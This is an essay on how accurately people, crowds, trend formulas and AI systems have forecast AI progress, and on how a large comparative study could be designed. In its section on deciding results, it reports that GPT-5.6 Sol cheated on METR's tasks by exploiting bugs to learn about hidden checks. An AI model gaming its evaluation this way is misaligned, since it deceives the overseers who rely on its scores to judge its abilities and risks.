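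Forecasts of AI's usefulness get harder to score as people find AI more useful, because fewer will volunteer to give it up for half of their tasks. Surveys are easier to run but less trustworthy. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup.

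### Opposite errors in biology

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute show more clearly how forecasts of AI's test scores differ from forecasts of its effects. In one, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a specialist test. Most expected it to happen only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

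In the later study, forecasters instead overestimated how well novices would do with AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial testing whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the main tasks. Only 5% did, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet.

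The forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do without AI, forecasting 12%, so part of their error had nothing to do with AI. This was especially true of the virologists, who forecast 40% with AI and 30% without. Superforecasters forecast 16% and 8%. Both groups expected AI to add about the same number of percentage points, and the virologists did worse mainly because they thought the work would be much easier for novices than it was.

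Experts in this field underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help people in practice. But different people answered the two surveys. The trial also used AI systems from mid-2025, so its result doesn't show how much later models would help.

### The subject, the data or the questions?

Forecasts of AI's effects were not always less accurate than forecasts of test scores, which counts against the idea that effects are inherently harder to predict. Relative to how much each quantity changed, the AI Digest's respondents forecast revenue more accurately than one of the five test scores, but public concern far less accurately than any of them. One revenue question and one opinion question are too few to establish a difference in accuracy between the two kinds of forecast.

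Epoch AI's analyst suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. This explanation fits the two trials, because earlier studies in which AI cut programmers' time by 21% or 56% had used artificial tasks, and nobody had measured the effect on experienced people working on their own projects. It fits the forecasts of public concern much less well, because Gallup asks Americans about the most important problem every month, and anyone who copied the latest figure would have easily beaten the median respondent. Revenue also had a trend to extrapolate, but growth sped up.

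The choice of questions probably explains more. A test score depends mainly on what AI systems can do and on whether somebody reports the result. The number of radiologists also depends on patients, insurers and hospital budgets, and the market value of a chip company depends on investors. Expertise in AI therefore helps much more with forecasting test scores. The best-known cases are also a biased sample. People still discuss Hinton's forecast and the developer trial because the results were so surprising, whereas a correct forecast that hospitals would gradually adopt a scanning tool would get little attention ten years later.

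Selection may not fully explain one recurring error. Hinton, the experts in the developer trial and the forecasters in the laboratory trial all seem to have inferred how much AI would help from what it could do, and all expected too much. The revenue miss need not contradict this, because revenue measures what customers pay rather than how much AI helps them, and the developers in METR's first trial would have paid for a tool that was slowing them down. Assuming that AI's effects arrive later than people expect would have improved the forecasts of those trials, but it would have worsened the revenue estimate, which was already too low by half.

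## Which forecasting methods have been most accurate about AI?

Forecasting methods can be compared fairly only when they are tested on the same questions or against the same baseline, and much of the record doesn't allow this. For example, Brooks's dates for robots and Hypermind's forecasts for MATH differ in too many ways to show whether a roboticist forecasts better than a paid crowd. The studies that do allow a fair comparison support combining forecasts over relying on any one person, and they suggest that people find it hard to beat a sensible trend line. They don't settle whether AI experts or superforecasters are more accurate.

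### Experts, superforecasters and two simple rules

The best comparison of different groups of forecasters is still the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute scored its participants on the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

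Two simple rules, forecasting no change from the latest value and extending the current trend, each did at least as well as individual participants from either group. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The median helps because people's errors often lie in opposite directions and partly cancel. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

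The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule can do well on such questions and still fail on AI. Suppose two forecasters answer 38 yes-or-no questions about whether something will change, and the only four changes are in AI. One follows a "no change" rule and always gives a 95% chance that things will stay the same. The other always gives an 80% chance.

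| Probability given to "no change" | Brier score, 34 other questions | Brier score, 4 AI questions | Brier score, all 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.097 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.103 |

Predicting "no change" is the more accurate method overall, but it is much less accurate on AI. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey forecast results on five real AI tests over a year and was more accurate than "no change" on all of them. Over a few months, however, "no change" was more accurate than AI 2027.

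Taking a median doesn't help when nearly everyone errs in the same direction. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament both gave too little probability to what AI achieved, so combining their forecasts could not have removed the error. The experts were closer on those questions, but later studies don't show a consistent advantage for them. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, the two groups' forecasts of METR's time horizon were almost identical, and superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial better than virologists did.

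### Was Metaculus near chance?

Metaculus, which anyone can join, is the main test of open-crowd forecasting. Its "Community Prediction" is a median that accounts for when people made their forecasts. The "Metaculus Prediction" gives more weight to people with better records and pushes the combined probability further from 50%.

In 2023 a critic pointed out that the Metaculus community's Brier score on AI questions was 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Metaculus replied with a review in which the score was 0.207. The critic's figure covered only the site's "artificial intelligence" category, in which about 33 yes-or-no questions had resolved. Metaculus pooled four categories, including machine learning and a series on AI progress, for a total of 64 yes-or-no questions. It also scored 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, using the CRPS, another measure on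 which lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | Skill score | CRPS, 88 continuous questions | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.44 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.27 | 0.103 | 0.40 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.25 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |

As Metaculus says, the larger sample is more informative, and 0.207 is better than always guessing 50%, but that is a weak baseline. In the critic's category, 36.5% of the events happened, so someone who always gave that probability would have scored 0.232 and narrowly beaten the community. If the same share of events happened in the larger sample, using this baseline there lowers the community's skill score from 0.17 to about 0.11. The larger sample is also still small. In a Metaculus simulation where the community's probabilities were exactly right, the community still scored worse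 than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

The crowd appears to do much better on the continuous questions, though part of this may come from the baseline. The baseline is an uninformed guess that spreads its probability evenly over the range the question allows, so a needlessly wide range makes any reasonable forecast look skilful. Giving more weight to good forecasters helped on the yes-or-no questions and slightly hurt on the continuous ones. Metaculus found that the community had been overconfident on its worst continuous questions, and that making its forecasts more extreme worsened the problem.

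Both sets of scores average over the whole time a question was open. They include forecasts people made shortly before the answer was known, so they are weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead. The questions also covered AI laws, company funding, export bans and the popularity of research topics, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean the crowd foresaw what AI systems would be able to do.

### Extending the curve of test scores

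The trend rule succeeded in the 2022 tournament, but forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend. On MATH, a straight line through the 2022 jump would have reached 100% by mid-2023, when the best actual score was 69.6%.

Researchers therefore fit an S-shaped curve:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* × *x* + *b*)))

Here *x* is something that grows fairly steadily, such as the release date or the logarithm of the computing power used to train a model, and *a* and *b* are estimated from the scores of past models. A step in *x* that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 7% only to 17%, and a score of 90% only to 96%. When every known score is near zero, forecasters can't tell from the data where the steep part of the curve begins. This may be one reason people have done badly at forecasting scores on tests that AI had barely started to solve.

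Owen fitted curves of this kind in 2024 to models from several developers, with training compute as *x*, but some developers get much more out of the same compute than others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) dealt with this by first estimating a few underlying abilities from the scores of 77 models on a set of common tests. A single weighted average of the tests, which the paper treats as general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages explained about 97%. Within each family of models, general ability rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, but a given level of ability predicted much the same score on a new test whichever family a model came from.

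Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a series of actions, and they describe the prediction as precise. But they started from GPT-4's scores on ordinary tests, so the model had already been built and tested. The method can replace an expensive test with cheap ones, but predicting when a score will be reached requires a separate forecast of how fast general ability will rise.

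Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made that forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* and measured how large the errors of such methods are. They ordered 38 models by release date and split the list into four parts. They then used each method to predict the scores in each part from all the earlier parts, across six tests. They first tested how well each measure predicts a model's scores when the measure itself is known. A single-number version of general ability had a typical error (root mean square) of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for training compute, the measure Owen used, and 14.6 for release date.

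They then tested complete forecasts for the best models of each period. Some of these forecasts used an intermediate measure, either general ability or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

| Route to the test score | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
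| Through Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through general ability | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The date was at least as useful as compute, which helps because developers no longer disclose the training compute of most leading models. Dates probably work because they also capture improvements in method. The differences in the table are uncertain, since only a few models were the best of their time, and the best-scoring of six methods will tend to look better in the test than it really is.

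Pimpale and colleagues also forecast results on three tests for January 2026, using the date to predict Elo rating and Elo rating to predict the results. The AI Digest survey had asked about the same three tests at almost the same date, so the extrapolated trend can be compared directly with the crowd's forecasts.

| Test | Score when the survey opened or was updated | Extended curve | Survey median | Result |
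|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve was slightly closer than the crowd on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and far worse on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues could use the best publicly reported scores for the first two, but for RE-Bench they had only eight models and no published scores from teams that had worked hard to get the most out of a model. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the method ignores the gains from letting a model think for longer. The forecasts were too low on Cybench and RE-Bench but too high on SWE-bench Verified. Three tests are too few to show that either method is better, but a two-step formula did about as well as 421 people on two of them.

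A model's score depends heavily on the effort put into running it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with simple software around it, and 62.2% with the best public software. That 29-point difference is larger than any error in the backtest, and neither compute nor release date can predict it for a single model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists other reasons why models with similar compute score differently, including the choice of data and the training after the main run. It suggests forecasting the best score attainable with a given amount of compute, instead of the average.

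Extrapolation works much better for a developer who controls the training recipe. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves to smaller training runs and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the compute, with an average error below 3 points. If the largest training runs double their compute every nine months, a rate that Pimpale and colleagues cite, 6.7 times is about two years of growth. The fit left out models that scored within 5 points of random guessing, because their results were too noisy. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found on one benchmark that forecasts were unreliable unless they drew on models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. An outsider forecasting next year's best score has neither a fixed recipe nor the compute figures,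 and will probably see errors closer to Pimpale and colleagues' 8 to 12 points.

Fye et al. found that quantitative methods also gave more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones for older technologies, while methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts of events that happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods at predicting when. The chess forecast for 1997 fits the conclusion about timing, since its date came from ratings. The conclusion about experts is less secure, because the experts and the quantitative methods forecast different events, and the experts may have chosen likelier ones.

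### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can now make forecasts. The best systems break a question into parts, search for recent news and for how often similar events have happened, and combine the estimates of several models.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with people. In *ForecastBench* (2024), 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters were each given 20 random questions from a set of 200, and each group was scored on its median forecast. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, by a modest margin. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had found several systems statistically indistinguishable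 from superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy found no significant difference (p = 0.41), which is weaker than showing that the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections have substance. The human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

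Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying crowd forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can see the current price or probability. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who only repeated the price would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where always saying 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. They came closest to clearly beating the price, but none of the 527 entries with enough answers to test did so after a correction for the number of tests. Of those entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, so most AI forecasters made the crowd forecast they received less accurate.

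AI results in live contests are harder to dismiss as copying an old baseline. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other systems came second and fifth. Luck plays a large part in a contest of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July, notes that a system from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring but was down to about 40th partway through the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such placings "exhibition results". The best systems and the best people now seem too close to rank with confidence.

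Forecasts of when AI would match top human forecasters also varied widely. In 2025 the election forecaster Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. If the July 2026 result counts as a match, Silver's ratio of actual to predicted time is below 0.1. Metaculus users gave only a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup, and one did. Trend extrapolation predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that general-purpose models could pass its community by April, but in May they were still approaching it, according to Astral Codex Ten.

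Nobody seems to have published a separate score for AI forecasters on questions about AI. Metaculus includes AI among the topics of FutureEval, its test of these systems, but its headline comparisons with people combine all the topics. ForecastBench's other half consists of questions generated from data on conflicts, economies, share prices and Wikipedia pages. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises such tests for including questions that matter little to most users, such as those on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. The summer cup included a question on whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data centres, but that concerns politics. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer by having language models predict benchmark scores from written descriptions, but this is a different task from forecasting what next year's models will score.

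Superforecasters underestimated AI so much in 2022 that matching them on this subject would not be much of an achievement for an AI forecaster. AI forecasters might do better at predicting AI's test scores than its wider effects. They are strongest on questions where it helps to look up a data series and work out base rates. In preliminary results from July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on such questions. Many of the questions that matter to governments are conditional, such as how a limit on chips would change the pace of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier.

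## What would a large comparative study have to measure?

A fair ranking of subdomains or methods needs a study designed for the purpose, and researchers have wanted one for some time. In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 people, most of them experienced in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, to say what the field should work on. Fifteen took part, and twelve of them rated the proposed questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. They rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, with an average of 4.62.

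Only eight people rated that question, and the second-ranked question, on how to make forecasts useful to decision-makers, scored 4.54, so the order of the top two means little. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also call validation the most feasible question, but at least six others scored higher than its 3.84 for feasibility. They wanted a large study of how well different methods do in different subdomains of AI, which nobody seems to have run, though they thought smaller studies would help too.

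### Choosing the questions

In most existing records, organisers or forecasters picked the questions that interested them. The 2016 survey had seven tasks about games and three about robots. Forecasts about robots and cars have mostly been about products and businesses, while those about mathematics have mostly been about test scores. So nobody can tell from these records whether robotics is hard to forecast or whether products and businesses are.

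Organisers could avoid this by listing the eligible tests and milestones in each subdomain and drawing questions from the list at random. Before drawing, they would divide the list by lead time and by kind of event (a test score, a public demonstration or use outside the laboratory). Gruetzemacher and colleagues call forecasts of less than two years near-term, those of two to five years mid-term, and anything longer long-term. Five subdomains, three lead times and three kinds of event would give 45 cells to fill. Some would take effort to fill, because the organisers would need robotics tests with published scores and figures on how many mathematicians use AI.

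The study would also have to group tests by how well AI systems were already scoring when the forecasts were made. Forecasters have done worst on tests that AI had barely begun to solve, and mathematics has had more of those than software. If every subdomain had tests with starting scores near 5%, 50% and 80%, researchers could check whether forecast accuracy still differs by subdomain when starting scores are the same.

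Questions drawn at random from the list will be representative of the list, but not necessarily of AI. People write tests for abilities they expect to improve, and stop using them once systems get nearly everything right. The list will also omit developments that nobody thought of, a gap Kott and Perconti admitted in their own review. A partial remedy is to ask a separate panel each year to name the ten most important developments in each subdomain, then count how many of them the questions covered.

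The National Research Council argues that a forecast succeeds if people make better decisions with it than they would have without it. A study of accuracy can't test that directly, but officials and managers could mark the questions whose answers would change their plans. The organisers could then report accuracy on those questions separately, in case forecasters are accurate mainly on the others.

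### Giving every method the same task

The study would mainly compare forecasts from AI researchers, superforecasters, an open crowd, AI systems and a few formulas that extend trends. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' panel rated the importance of methods as well as questions. Combining statistics with human judgement scored 4.52, while forecasting tournaments scored only 2.99, close to the bottom. Tournaments have since produced much of the evidence that can be scored, which suggests testing methods rather than voting on them. Only six people rated the combined method and eight rated tournaments, so the ratings are weak evidence of what experts in general think.

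All the entrants should answer the same questions in the same week. OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was open, so people who answered after the announcement had information relevant to the FrontierMath question that earlier respondents lacked. Entrants should also receive the past scores on each test. Many superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had missed a result that was already public, and a comparison of methods shouldn't depend on who had seen the latest results.

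Organisers should hide the entrants' forecasts from each other until the week is over. Otherwise an AI system can copy the crowd, as critics suspect some have done on ForecastBench. People who work in groups should each record a forecast before discussing it, because one forceful person can sway the rest. Organisers also need to record the exact model and instructions behind each AI system, since a company may replace the model within months.

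Every answer should be a full probability distribution. For a test score, forecasters would give a probability for each range of scores, and for a milestone, they would give one for each year, plus the chance that it never happens. The 2016 survey recorded only three points on each curve, so Levermore had to round. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest experiments with software that lets people draw such distributions. The choice of software matters because Hypermind's limited how wide some forecasts could be. People answer very differently when asked for dates than when asked for probabilities, so each wording should go to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters.

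The organisers would have to choose the baselines before the results are known, because choosing them afterwards can make the same forecasts look skilful or useless. Test-score forecasts should have at least two baselines, "no change" and an S-shaped curve fitted by a stated rule to stated data. For yes-or-no questions, the organisers could use the share of similar events that happened in earlier rounds. In the first round, they would have to take a rate from older records and say which ones they used.

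Finally, they should publish every forecast once the round closes, including forecasts on questions they later cancel. The speech researchers of 1997 kept their results private. A more recent case involves ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit ARC Prize in which AI systems play unfamiliar games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, before the launch, ARC Prize staff expected AI to keep needing more moves than people, even in games it could finish. Astra, an OpenAI model, instead used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize deserves credit for mentioning this, but it gives no date or probability, so nobody can score the forecast.

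### Deciding what happened

The most obvious fault in several records is that forecasters graded themselves. Independent judges would fix that, but some grading would still be difficult, because in 2026 even the people who run the best-known tests have struggled to determine what an AI system scored.

The first case is SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test on which scores fell short of the AI Digest respondents' forecast. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it did not request.

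The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the test, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI's analyst had in mind when he doubted that faults explained the plateau. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would have scored about 84%, so the respondents' forecast of 88% was almost out of reach. But OpenAI found that all the leading models it checked had been trained on some of the problems and solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. Because nobody knows how much the faulty tests lowered scores or how much the leaked solutions raised them, nobody can say what the respondents' error would have been on a sound test.

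Replacing the test has not helped much. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Expert review does not guarantee a sound test either, since three experts had reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release.

FrontierMath had errors too, in 42% of its problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, which left 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected set and that their ranking stayed much the same.

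This casts doubt on one of the best forecasts in the record. The AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, but the same system would presumably have scored higher on corrected problems, making their forecast too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the set-up also changed seven weeks before the deadline, when Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem because they kept running out. Respondents had made their forecasts nearly a year earlier and could hardly have known about this. Forecasts of which company would lead are affected much less by such corrections than forecasts of a score, which is a reason to ask for both.

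ARC-AGI-3 had no faulty problems to correct, but GPT-6 Astra still got two very different scores when ARC Prize ran it with two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

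| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose a forecaster had given a 20% chance that some model would pass 90% by the end of September 2026. Her Brier score would be 0.04 with the Standard harness and 0.64 with the other. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the other to see what a model can do with its maker's tools, and it now publishes both results. A forecaster therefore has to know which harness's result she is predicting.

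Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described much the same effect on Sol in July. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its Astra announcement after publication and later reversed at least one of the changes. Judges should therefore wait a fixed time after an announcement, perhaps two months, and keep copies of the pages they rely on.

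METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol is the hardest case because the model cheated. On some tasks, it exploited bugs in the test software to get information about hidden checks. METR (2026) used three methods to calculate the length of task that Sol completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
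| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

A forecast of 24 hours is about twice the first figure and less than a tenth of the last. METR does not consider any of the three reliable. It used other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. That is a sensible way to assess a model's risks, but judges in a forecasting study must not use it. If they relied on the trend to decide what had happened, forecasters who had extended the trend would get credit they had not earned.

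METR did this evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and there is no sign that it did. A study that relied on such reports would still need to check their independence by noting who could have blocked them.

Each question should therefore specify the test version, the harness, the spending limit, who runs the test and how cheating is treated. Two judges who have not seen the forecasts would independently decide each answer, and a panel would settle their disagreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention "resolution councils" of this kind for questions that are hard to settle.

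Even a well-worded forecasting question can't account for a test that turns out to be 42% wrong. Cancelling such questions would remove many of those on which AI had moved fastest, because auditors tend to look hardest at tests where the best systems are getting stuck or nearing the top. That would make forecasters who expected slow progress look better. It would be safer to score each forecast twice, against the figure published at the deadline and against the corrected figure. The first score shows whether people predicted the published result, and the second comes nearer to showing whether they predicted the ability. If a ranking of forecasting methods changes between the two scores, the study hasn't established that ranking.

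### How many questions would it take?

The number depends on how much scores vary from question to question. The inputs here are assumptions that a pilot study would have to check. Suppose that the standard deviation of a forecaster's Brier scores on single questions is 0.25, and that the organisers want to detect a difference of 0.05 between two subdomains. That is slightly more than the Metaculus community's lead over always saying 50%. They want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. With *s* for the standard deviation and *d* for the difference,

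Questions per subdomain = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

The two numbers in brackets come from the normal distribution, 1.96 for the false alarms and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The study therefore needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.0625 / 0.0025 = 392 questions in each subdomain.

The assumed standard deviation of 0.25 is reasonable, and possibly a little low. A well-calibrated forecaster who always says 20% or 80% has Brier scores with a standard deviation of 0.24. For Levermore's rounded forecasts on the 32 tasks of the 2016 survey, the figure was 0.30, which would raise the requirement to 565. Raw Brier scores make forecasters look better in subdomains where events are rare, so the study should compare gains over the baseline instead. Nobody has published how much those gains vary.

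Existing records are much smaller than this. Metaculus's 2023 review covered 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. If half had concerned one subdomain and half another, a comparison could have reliably detected only a difference in scores of about 0.18 or more, which is almost as large as the community's score itself (0.207).

Comparing two methods takes far fewer questions, because the organisers can test both on the same ones. An easy question is easy for both, so its difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The factor of 2 disappears from the formula, and if the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the organisers need 7.84 × 0.01 / 0.0025, or 32 questions.

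This figure is somewhat optimistic. A standard deviation of 0.1 is about right for two methods whose forecasts differ by 10 percentage points on events with even odds. For their Brier scores to also differ by 0.05, both methods must be badly wrong, for instance by 20 and 30 points. If the forecasts differ by 20 points, the standard deviation is nearer 0.2 and the study needs 126 questions, which is still less than a third of 392.

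### One new model can settle twenty questions

These calculations assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence. But in AI, a single new model often raises the scores on many tests within weeks. Someone who underestimated that model will be wrong about all of those tests, so twenty bad forecasts may reflect one mistake.

Statisticians allow for this with a multiplier. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the scores within a group have a correlation of *r*,

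Multiplier = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With 20 questions in each group and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, which raises the number of questions needed from 392 to about 2,630. Each group of 20 provides only about as much information as three independent questions.

| Questions per group | Multiplier | Questions per subdomain | Groups per subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
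| 1 | 1 | 392 | 392 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 862 | 173 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 2,626 | 132 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 12,034 | 121 |

Adding questions to a group soon stops helping. A study with these inputs needs at least 118 groups in each subdomain, however many questions each group contains. If a group is all the questions that resolve in one half-year, 118 groups take 59 years.

Fortunately, the two subdomains share some shocks. A new language model usually raises scores in both mathematics and software, and if it reduces a forecaster's accuracy equally in both, the difference between them doesn't change. Suppose the correlation between questions that resolve in the same half-year is 0.3 within a subdomain and 0.2 across subdomains. The multiplier for groups of 20 is then 0.7 + 20 × (0.3 − 0.2), or 2.7, and the study needs about 1,060 questions per subdomain over 53 half-years.

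The shocks don't cancel completely, because models differ in what they are good at. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a recent model that set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematics tests. The same model scored 164 on the matching software index, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI also finds that Claude models have usually done better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general level suggests. A forecaster's errors in the two subdomains could therefore depend on which company released a model just before the deadline.

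Twenty-six years is still too long, so the organisers would have to look for larger differences. Doubling the difference to 0.10 cuts the requirements to a quarter, or about 265 questions per subdomain over 13 or 14 half-years (roughly seven years). The study may need to run longer than that, because forecasts made several years ahead all depend on the same intervening models, so results from different half-years are not independent. A study of realistic length could probably detect that one subdomain is much harder to forecast than another, but not that it is slightly harder.

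Correlation between questions also affects comparisons between methods. If superforecasters always expect less progress than AI researchers do, one strong model will make the researchers look better on every test where it raises the score. If the differences between methods have the same correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 210 questions instead of 32. The true correlation could be much lower if neither method consistently expects more progress than the other. This correlation would be one of the most useful things for a pilot to measure, because all the larger question counts depend on it.

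### Separating subdomain, method, lead time and year

Simple averages would still mislead if, for example, most of the robotics questions had long lead times. A statistical model can estimate each influence while holding the others fixed. Write *G* for the amount by which a method's score on one question beats the baseline's. Then

*G* = average + subdomain + method + (*b* × log of lead time) + year + (subdomain and method together) + question + shock + remainder

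The subdomain term is the gain or loss in accuracy from asking about robotics instead of mathematics, with the same method and lead time. The method term is the corresponding gain or loss from changing the method. The number *b* measures how fast accuracy falls as lead time grows. Because the model uses the logarithm of lead time, going from one year to two has the same effect as going from five to ten. The combined term allows a method to work well in one subdomain and poorly in another. Trend lines, for example, might work well for test scores and poorly for robots. The question term covers whatever makes one question hard for everybody, and the shock term covers effects shared by a group of questions.

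The effect of lead time is easy to confuse with the effect of the year being forecast. If everyone makes forecasts in 2027, all the questions due in 2028 have short lead times and all those due in 2032 have long ones. Poor results for 2032 could mean that five years is too far ahead to forecast well, or that 2032 was an unusual year. The 2022 tournament has this weakness because its participants made all their forecasts in the same few months. A study can avoid it by asking about the end of 2032 in 2027, 2029 and 2031, which gives three forecasts of the same outcome at different lead times.

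Even so, no model can fully separate the effects of the forecast year, the result year and the lead time, because any two determine the third. If forecasters improve with experience while AI becomes more erratic, the two trends can hide each other. The organisers would have to leave out one of the three variables and say so.

The study should fit the same model to signed errors as it fits to accuracy, measuring each error by where the result fell in the forecast distribution. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the 2016 survey's errors on games and text were in opposite directions.

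Five subdomains give ten pairs to compare. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be about 40%. The organisers can reduce this risk by naming in advance the two or three comparisons they care about most. They can also use a statistical model that pulls the estimate for a subdomain with few questions towards the overall average, so that a lucky run on fifteen robotics questions isn't reported as a real difference.

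### What existing projects already supply

Few of these parts would be new. Most already exist in some project, but no project has all of them.

| Part of the design | Closest existing example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random allocation of questions | 2016 survey, which gave each person four tasks at random | People had chosen the 32 tasks by hand |
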